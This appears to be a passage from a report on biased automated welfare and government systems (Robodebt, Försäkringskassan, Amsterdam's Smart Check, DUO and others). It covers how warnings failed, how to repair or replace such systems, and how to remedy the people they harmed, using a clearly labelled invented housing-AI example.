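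IMY, the Swedish data-protection regulator, opened an inspection in June 2025. Försäkringskassan replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no plans to bring it back, according to IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). IMY closed the case on 18 November without deciding whether the model had been lawful.

Sweden's Försäkringskassan didn't concede bias either. It told Computer Weekly, for *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, that it had stopped using the model so that it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. It added that the absence data it now receives from employers should be fairly accurate for the same purpose. About two months before the withdrawal, Försäkringskassan (2025) had told the government that risk profiles were an effective tool against benefit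 crime. In a 2026 report, the agency describes developing and evaluating more of them, so withdrawing the model didn't end its practice of scoring people.

The table puts the five cases side by side.

| System | Start of the system or fault | Numbers | Public warning | What prompted the change | What ended, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people | Heavy criticism by the end of 2016 | Public criticism and a Federal Court case | Debts based only on averaging, November 2019 |
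| Dutch childcare-benefit model | 2014, when the authority should have removed the data | Dual nationality still on record for over 1.4 million people in May 2018 | The scandal became public in 2018 | Press reports and the regulator's investigation | Use of dual nationality; data deleted by mid-2020 |
| MiDAS | Late 2013 | 93% of the reviewed fraud findings wrong | State review, reported in December 2016 | Growing evidence of errors | Reforms agreed in 2017; replacement still pending in December 2023 |
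| UK visa tool | 2015 | No reliable figure for the disparity | JCWI's claim, June 2020 | The same claim | The whole tool, 7 August 2020 |
| Swedish fraud model | 2013 | Women without mistakes flagged at over 1.7 times the rate for men (2017 data) | Inspectorate's report, 2018 | Press report of November 2024 and regulator's inspection of June 2025 | One model, around the start of August 2025 |

Robodebt continued for about three years after heavy criticism began, and the Swedish model stayed in use for seven years after the inspectorate's report. The British government withdrew its tool within about two months of JCWI's claim, but the tool had already been sorting applicants for five years.

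### Who noticed, and who made them stop

Claimants were well placed to notice a false accusation, since they usually know whether they have hidden any income. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts all raised concerns about Robodebt, and that ministers dismissed or ignored them. Tribunal decisions support this account, which comes from a government describing its opponents' failure. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the tribunal that hears benefit appeals struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases. Each ruling helped only one person, and the government kept using the method for everyone else.

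Staff inside an agency may know about a fault long before outsiders do, but they have little power to stop the system. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* (2024) recounts that in 2020 Försäkringskassan's own data protection officer questioned whether its fraud scoring was legal. The agency used the model for another five years.

The ISF, the independent Swedish inspectorate that supervises Försäkringskassan, also failed at first to stop the model. It obtained data on the model and concluded in 2018 that the model's design did not treat people equally. Försäkringskassan rejected the conclusion and questioned whether the inspectorate's tests were an accepted way of measuring equal treatment. But the ISF kept the dataset, and when Försäkringskassan refused to give it to the journalists, they got it from the ISF. *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, IMY's first letter to the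 agency, cites the resulting article among the reasons for opening the inspection. The dataset thus helped others stop the model seven years after the ISF's finding.

In these cases, journalists and campaigners mostly obtained records and took them to somebody with more power. The Dutch broadcaster RTL and the newspaper *Trouw* reported jointly on suspicions of ethnic profiling at the tax authority, and RTL established that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) was examining at least two indications of it, according to Computable.

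The prospect of a court hearing may be enough to make a government withdraw a system. JCWI and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, asked the High Court in June 2020 to declare the visa tool unlawful. *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) reports that government lawyers wrote on 3 August that the Home Office would stop using it. The case therefore ended without a ruling and set no precedent. JCWI described it as the first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system in the UK, according to SCL's *Home Office to change "visa-streaming" algorithm* (2020).

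Regulators can investigate without waiting for a victim to sue, although the Dutch data protection authority (AP) was slow. It published its findings in July 2020, and the junior finance minister accepted them at once, as the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) later reminded parliament. The AP fined the finance minister €2.75 million 16 months after publishing the findings, by which time the tax authority had deleted the data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). Pinsent Masons reports that the AP departed from its usual penalty policy, which one of the firm's lawyers took as a sign that the regulator considered the breach severe. Still, a fine on a ministry mostly moves public money from one account to another, so the published findings probably mattered more.

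Withdrawing a system can also protect the institution that ran it. The Home Office and Försäkringskassan both withdrew their systems before anyone had ruled on whether the systems were lawful. In Sweden, the regulator then dropped its inquiry because there was nothing left to inspect. That may be a sensible use of a regulator's time, but parents whom the model had wrongly flagged in earlier years got no finding they could rely on. On the invented appeals board, the housing department might similarly retire the AI a week before the review board was due to report. The charter should therefore require the review board to finish its investigation even if the AI has been retired.

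### Why the warnings failed

Robodebt continued partly because the people in charge didn't want to hear that it was illegal. The New Daily reports that the royal commission heard evidence of officials ignoring legal advice. In the preface to the commission's report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes described how far public servants went to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal foundation. The government had already received heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, so better error statistics would not have helped much.

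Expected savings may have influenced the Swedish agency too. Försäkringskassan estimated that parents defrauded the sick-child benefit of 800 million kronor (about €69 million) a year, and it used figures like this to defend both the model and the secrecy around it. Lighthouse Reports found that the estimate came from a random sample in which case workers had looked for wrongly paid days. The agency counted any application with two or more such days as fraud, although nobody had checked whether the mistakes were deliberate. Nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes met this threshold, while just over 6% would have met a threshold of four days. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds in this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. Prosecutors reported 1,054 outcomes the following year, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. The low number of convictions doesn't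 prove that fraud is rare, because intent is hard to establish, but the estimate was a poor reason for refusing scrutiny.

In the Netherlands and Australia, claimants had to prove their innocence. Amnesty International reports that the Dutch tax authority asked parents for more evidence that they were entitled to benefits, but often didn't answer when they asked what was missing or wrong. In Australia, a person who disputed a Robodebt notice for 2010–11 would have needed payslips that were at least four years old when the scheme began. Putting the burden of proof on claimants hides errors, because an agency that records a debt as valid whenever the claimant fails to disprove it will see few mistakes in its own files.

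Secrecy also makes complaints less likely. Försäkringskassan did not tell people that an algorithm had flagged them, so they had no reason to complain about it. The agency also refused the journalists' requests for information. When they asked, as an experiment, for figures it had already printed in its annual reports, it replied that these were confidential. The official in charge of the algorithm said he didn't think the agency needed to be more open.

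Even an agency that welcomes complaints can miss a disparity if it never compares groups. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) covers seven agencies, including Försäkringskassan, the police and the tax agency. The full report (Riksrevisionen, 2026) found that they relied mainly on complaints and rarely compared outcomes between groups on their own initiative. Some saw no need to look for discrimination because they received few complaints about it. Most checked the quality of decisions in some way, but a representative of one agency said a reviewer would notice a difference between groups only by chance. The tax agency had reviewed about 1,000 cases for biased language and found none, but it didn't check whether one group got worse decisions.

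The agencies told the auditors that they were unsure which personal data the law allowed them to use. This is a real difficulty, but most had not looked into what they could lawfully do. Some already compared people born in Sweden with people born abroad for other purposes, but only the police had used such a comparison to look for ethnic discrimination. A study for the police found that when a drug suspect's mother was born in Africa or south-west Asia, investigators dropped about 30% of cases on the ground that no crime had occurred, compared with about 15% when she was born in a Nordic country. This is a kind of outcome test and has the weaknesses of any such test, but nobody would have known about the difference without group data.

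Försäkringskassan eventually designed a fairness test for its models, but it is unclear whether the agency ever used it. The test compares a group's share of the people the model selects with its share of a random sample. A group passes if its share has not doubled or halved and has not moved by more than 30 percentage points. If women made up 50% of the random sample, they could make up 79% of the people selected and still pass. A group that fails gets a second test, which compares its share of the people selected with its share of those selected correctly and allows a gap of 10 percentage points. The journalists applied both tests to the 2017 data and found that the model would have passed without any changes.

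Several overseers were also too weak or too passive. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the royal commission criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office and the information commissioner's office over Robodebt. The Ombudsman's office later exposed the unlawful cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework, so an overseer can improve. In Sweden, the Discrimination Ombudsman can supervise decisions about individuals at only a few agencies. Riksrevisionen explains that at others, including the police and customs, the Discrimination Ombudsman can examine how staff treat people but not the decisions themselves, a remit that would not let an overseer investigate a biased model.

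The Swedish agency also told its critics that being unfairly picked for investigation was no disadvantage, because a human investigator always made the final decision. Experiments on human oversight give little reason to be confident in that safeguard. In any case, the agency delayed payments while it investigated, so a parent whom the investigator eventually cleared could have gone weeks without money.

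### A model that seems to have survived

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to select claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for possible fraud investigation. In February 2024 the department assessed the model and found statistically significant disparities in whom it referred, and in the outcomes, for every protected characteristic analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. The findings became public only because the Public Law Project, a charity, obtained the assessment under freedom-of-information law. In July 2025 campaigners again criticised the department for not being transparent about its use of AI. Computer Weekly, writing after Sweden withdrew its system, describes the criticism of the British model but mentions no decision to stop using it.

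The department may have been right to keep the model, since a statistically significant disparity can be small and is not necessarily caused by errors. To judge the model, an outsider would need to know how often it wrongly refers people in each group and how often staff catch those errors. The Swedish journalists could calculate the rate of wrong referrals because they had a random sample with the result of each investigation.

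In both the British and Swedish cases, an official assessment first found disparities and the department kept using its model. The Swedish model was still in use in 2023, five years after the inspectorate's report. Journalists then published the individual-level data, and a regulator with legal powers started asking questions. The British model's continued use so far therefore doesn't show that it is sound.

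### The corrections that nobody hears about

These five cases became famous because the systems harmed many people or because critics forced the government to respond, and usually both, so they are a poor guide to how often institutions correct themselves. Suppose that in each of two countries, 100 public bodies discover a serious fault in an automated system. In one country, staff fix 90 of the faults within a month and tell nobody, while in the other they fix only 20. If five of the remaining faults in each country become national scandals, newspaper readers in both countries will read about five agencies that ignored every warning.

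Some withdrawals seem to have been quieter. *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions had shelved at least half a dozen AI prototypes, including tools for training staff and speeding up disability payments. The department had promoted two of them only two months earlier. The prototypes may have failed for ordinary reasons such as cost. Amsterdam also dropped a welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, after a pilot. Agencies can abandon a system much more easily at the prototype or pilot stage, before they have reorganised their work around it.

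The known cases also undercount faulty systems, because some faults never come to light. If agencies rarely compare outcomes between groups, as the Swedish auditors found, some are probably running biased systems that nobody has questioned. Famous cases provide almost no evidence about systems that were wrongly withdrawn. Försäkringskassan thought its risk profiles worked, and nobody has published an estimate of how many improper payments its withdrawn model would have caught.

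The cases therefore help explain how warnings get lost, but they can't show how often this happens. A public register would help if each public body recorded every suspension or withdrawal of an automated system, including suspensions that turned out to be unnecessary, with the date of the first complaint, the reason and the result of any investigation. The invented city could start by recording suspensions and withdrawals of its own AI.

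## When should a biased system be corrected, and when replaced?

Repairing a biased system is often quicker than replacing it, and keeps whatever the system does well. But a repair can fail without anyone noticing, or shift the harm to other people. Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, its welfare-fraud model, only after staff had tried to remove the bias and thought they had succeeded.

### Where each correction acts

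Researchers usually sort corrections by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, or how much weight each record carries. In-processing changes the training itself, for example by penalising a model whose error rates differ between groups. Post-processing changes the model's output but not the model itself, for example by moving the score at which it grants a claim. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341 publications, counted 212 that used in-processing, 123 that used pre-processing and 56 that used post-processing; some used more than one.

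Some methods of correcting bias require access that public bodies may not have when they rent their software. According to *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), pre-processing requires access to the training data, and in-processing requires access to the model. Post-processing generally works on any model, so a city can often use it even if the supplier shares only the scores.

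There are two more ways to correct a language model. The operator can rewrite its instructions, or someone with the model's files can edit its internal representations, as Karvonen and Marks did in their hiring tests. *CogBias* (2026) describes a common version of such editing, which takes the difference between the model's activations for contrasting prompts and adds it while the model is running. The edit could overshoot, so researchers check for side effects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested an edit meant to reduce dialect bias, and found that the edited model's text seemed exaggerated in 5.1% of comparisons and the unedited model's in 35.2%.

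The table applies each correction to the housing AI in the invented city, which wrongly refuses self-employed tenants.

| Correction | What the city needs | At the housing department |
|---|---|---|
| Data or weights | The training records, and somebody to retrain the model | Correct the wrongful refusals in the records before training |
| Training constraints | Control over training | Penalise unequal rates of wrongful refusal |
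| Threshold | The AI's score for each claim | Grant claims at a lower score |
| Instructions | Control over the instructions | Delete the line that treats a missing payslip as missing income |
| Internal representations | The model's files | Reduce the effect of self-employment on the model's activations |
| Powers | Authority over the AI's role | Give self-employed tenants' claims to staff |

Deleting the line about payslips is the best of these options, because it removes the cause and doesn't require the AI to treat anyone differently. Narrowing the AI's powers doesn't fix the bias, but it protects tenants while someone looks for the cause.

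### Moving the threshold

Suppose nobody has found the payslip line yet. The AI scores each claim from 0 to 100 and grants those that score 70 or above. It deducts points for a missing payslip, so many eligible self-employed tenants score between 50 and 69. The table uses invented numbers to show how two possible changes would affect one month's 1,000 claims.

| Threshold | Eligible self-employed refused | Ineligible self-employed granted | Eligible others refused | Ineligible others granted | Accuracy |
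|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 for everyone (now) | 30 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 96.0% |
| 50 for everyone | 4 | 8 | 1 | 90 | 89.7% |
| 50 for the self-employed, 70 for others | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 97.8% |

Lowering the threshold for everyone would help 30 eligible tenants, 26 of them self-employed, but the city would also pay 93 more people who don't qualify. Lowering it only for the self-employed would help the same 26 people and add eight grants to people who don't qualify. The share of eligible self-employed tenants who are refused would fall from 37.5% to 5%, compared with 0.7% for other eligible tenants.

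The separate threshold improves accuracy because self-employed tenants who score between 50 and 69 are more likely to be eligible than other tenants with the same scores. In that range, 26 of the 34 self-employed tenants are eligible, compared with four of the 89 others. If a score of 60 meant the same chance of eligibility for everyone, separate thresholds would usually make the AI less accurate. The four eligible tenants who aren't self-employed still have a complaint, because the city refuses them at scores that would get a self-employed tenant the benefit.

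The law may forbid such a correction. A city can probably justify treating the self-employed differently, since they have different documents. But since 1991, Title VII has prohibited American employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. European law also prohibits treating people differently because of ethnicity, with narrow exceptions. An institution can use group data to train a system but not to make individual decisions, as Amsterdam did. This is probably easier to defend, but it is not automatically lawful.

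A successful correction also doesn't prove that a system is lawful. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* describes a report that the computer scientist Hilde Weerts wrote for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. She concluded that fairness methods can measure a difference between groups but can't determine whether there is a good reason for it. She also warned against just telling a system to produce equal results, because it can do so in countless ways, many of them unrelated to why people wanted equality. For example, the housing department could equalise its refusal rates by wrongly refusing more people with ordinary jobs.

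### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw*. In 2019 the city began designing an AI system, Smart Check, to do the caseworkers' screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among them and save €2.4 million a year.

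The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can interpret, left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

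In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to stop, arguing that processing everyone's data this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped some variables in response, including age, but carried on.

The city also chose its measure of bias in advance. It decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of every group, because an unnecessary investigation is a burden. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. Dutch applicants fared worse on another measure, much as different measures conflicted in the COMPAS dispute. Of the applicants the model flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch were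 flagged wrongly.

### A repair that held until the pilot

In May 2022 the city ran the model on about 11 months of recent applications, and staff reinvestigated the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then checked its caseworkers in the same way, which few institutions do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

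To correct the model, the team changed the weights of its training records. Suppose caseworkers found 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants worth investigating. Reweighting counts each of the 60 as 0.83 of a record and each of the 40 as 1.25, so each group counts as having 50 such cases. Among applicants not worth investigating, the non-Western ones count for more. The retrained model is then less likely to associate errors with facts that are common among non-Western applicants.

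This worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city hadn't looked at parents, and Lighthouse Reports found that the existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown.

The pilot on live applications ran in 2023, from April to August according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's own research platform, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was also now biased against the opposite groups. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often than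 non-Dutch ones.

The account on the city's platform is more favorable. It says the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. "Inconclusive" may be fair. Suppose, for illustration, that the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −0.3 to 7 percentage points, which narrowly includes zero, so chance could explain it. But an inconclusive result gave the city no reason to believe that the repair had worked.

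The accounts also conflict on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. Pulitzer Center says they did, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced them, which left the city with no human decisions to compare with the model's. Any institution testing a repair should have staff independently decide a random share of the same cases, so that it can make this comparison.

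In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Was Amsterdam right to stop?

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, thought the project was unfixable. Before the pilot, he had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women or migrant women in certain districts, and that this bias would be hard to detect. More fundamentally, he doubted that a government should be allowed to use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. In his view, the city used every tool that responsible-AI experts recommend and still continued with a bad idea.

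Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, which would have produced more data and perhaps an explanation. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping was also a choice, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

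Berkers and Chen are right about the caseworkers, but their point supports correcting the caseworkers too more than it supports keeping Smart Check. By the journalists' account, Smart Check was no better than the caseworkers at finding errors. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. An institution has little reason to accept uncertainty about a system's bias when the system offers no clear benefit. De Zwart's objection would rule out even a model that was fairer and more accurate than any caseworker, and a single failed pilot can't show that such a model should be rejected.

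Amsterdam also stopped early enough to limit the damage, after 1,600 applications, whereas the Swedish agency ran its model for 12 years.

### When to give up on a repair

An institution should replace a system, or at least stop using it, when nobody can explain the bias. Smart Check had two problems in the pilot, and Lighthouse Reports could explain only one of them. Caseworkers had found more than half of the applicants in the training data worth investigating, but they normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model probably overestimated the risk of errors and flagged too readily. Raising the threshold could have fixed that. The other problem was that the bias changed direction, and without knowing why, the team couldn't predict what another round of reweighting would do.

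A fault that returns after a repair is also a reason to replace the system, since it suggests the repair treated only a symptom. The charter could, for instance, allow one repair and require a replacement if the same disparity exceeds the limit again within six months. The team should test the repair on cases it didn't use in the design, and check the results for every group the charter names. Otherwise, it may miss people like Amsterdam's parents.

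Sometimes the task itself is biased. Smart Check predicted which applications were "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that this label depended on subjective judgement. A model that predicted that label perfectly would reproduce whatever prejudices the caseworkers had. Retraining can't fix this, so the institution has to define a new task, such as predicting confirmed errors above a certain sum, and build or buy a system for it. De Zwart suggested the more radical change of looking for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

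A supplier that refuses access to its system can make replacement the only option. The housing department could first try rewriting its own instructions, moving a threshold if it receives scores, or narrowing the AI's powers. If none of these works, it has to rely on the supplier to find the fault and can't inspect the repair. It should at least be able to test the repaired system on the department's own claims, and if the supplier refuses even this, the department should replace the system.

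Repair is better than replacement when investigators can reproduce the fault, remove it with one change, and show on new cases that no other group is worse off. The payslip line would meet these conditions. Replacing the model over one sentence in the instructions would take the city months and might introduce faults that nobody has looked for.

### Successors with the same bias

A new system can inherit the old one's bias if it learns from the same records. In a year, the housing AI wrongly refuses 360 self-employed tenants, and the department's files record each as ineligible. A successor that learned to match those files perfectly would refuse all 360. Buying from a different supplier wouldn't help, and even systems with different training tend to share errors. Before training a successor, staff need to decide a sample of the old claims again under the law, including enough refusals, and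 correct the records.

People who would replace a system need the same test. The case of DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, shows how badly they could do. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and DUO used a simple algorithm to look for students who falsely claimed to have moved out. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), the algorithm gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180 based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. Staff then chose whom to visit from the resulting list.

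An audit that the Dutch education ministry reported to parliament found that DUO's algorithm labelled students with a non-European migration background as high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and that staff selected them for home visits six times as often (Ministerie van OCW, 2024). Even if the second figure includes the algorithm's effect, the staff roughly tripled the disparity. The audit found no sign that individual officials had done this deliberately, but their instructions may have contributed, for example by excluding student housing from visits. If DUO had switched off the algorithm and left the selection to its staff, most of the bias might have remained.

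DUO instead switched to a random sample in June 2023, leaving out only some vulnerable students. Random selection gives all the remaining students the same chance of a visit, though it probably sends inspectors to more honest students for each case of fraud they find. It also produces data for testing any later method. Analysis of random samples from 2014 and 2017 showed that age and level of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them.

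People disagree about whether DUO should go back to risk scores. The minister said in 2024 that some targeting still seemed necessary for effective checks, and the agency is developing a new process. Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in its services altogether.

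### Reopening past decisions

Correcting or replacing a biased system does not help the people it has already harmed. DUO's case began when journalists reported in June 2023 that it mostly checked students with a migration background. Punt's *Door DUO gediscrimineerde studenten krijgen schadevergoeding tot 2.000 euro* (2026) reports that 97% of the students in court cases over the checks had such a background, and that DUO lost a quarter of those cases.

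To measure the bias, DUO needed data on students' origins, which it didn't have. Statistics Netherlands supplied aggregate figures for five separate years between 2014 and 2022, so DUO never learned any individual's background. It didn't need to, because the selection process had been the same for everyone.

In March 2024 the government acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised. That October a court excluded the evidence from one home visit because DUO had selected the student through a discriminatory process, and it annulled the decision based on that evidence. The ministry expected to lose the roughly 80 other pending cases for the same reason. For students who had never appealed, or had already lost, the decisions were legally final. But Dutch law lets people ask for a closed case to be reopened when new facts emerge, and the minister accepted that the discovery of the bias was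 a new fact.

In November 2024 he decided not to wait for requests and announced that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment order that had resulted from the checks between 2012 and June 2023. The reversals covered about 10,000 students and would cost €47 million, plus €14 million for administration. He argued that students shouldn't have to go to court to get their rights, and that handling all the cases together would be cheaper.

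Refunds don't cover other harm from a wrongful penalty, such as debt or distress. In April 2026 the ministry accepted that the state was also liable for this harm, and Ministerie van OCW (2026) set out the offers.

| Group | Number of students | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Fined or ordered to repay, 2012–2023 | About 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
| Visited without financial consequences, 2012–2023 | About 12,000 | €500 |
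| Visited during earlier pilots, 2009–2012 | Up to 4,000 | The same sums, if they come forward |

A student who chooses an individual assessment permanently gives up the €2,000 and may end up with less, so the ministry is paying for independent legal advice. DUO will handle the claims itself, although some students doubted that it would be objective. The scheme should cost €80 million. About half of that is for administration, which is more than the flat offers to the first two groups would total (€26 million before interest). The last individual assessments may not finish until 2030.

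Some of the money will go to students who did cheat. The minister confirmed this when members of parliament asked, according to Hart van Nederland's *DUO moet studenten compenseren*. One of those members, Diederik Boomsma, accepted that people wrongly labelled as fraudsters deserve compensation (Boomsma, 2026, *Motie van het lid Boomsma*). But DUO has no lawful way to tell them apart from those who cheated, because the evidence from the visits is unusable and nobody can now check where a student was living in 2014.

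The housing department in the invented city could be more precise, because it still has the tenants' tax returns on file. If the payslip fault lasted a year, the AI refused 600 self-employed tenants, 360 of them wrongly. The log records which decisions were made under the faulty instructions, and at 40 minutes per claim, staff could recheck all 600 in 400 hours. The 360 would get their arrears, with compensation for any who had lost a home or borrowed money to keep it, and the other 240 would get a proper explanation. Waiting for appeals would be much cheaper, but wrongly refused tenants who didn't appeal would never get their money.
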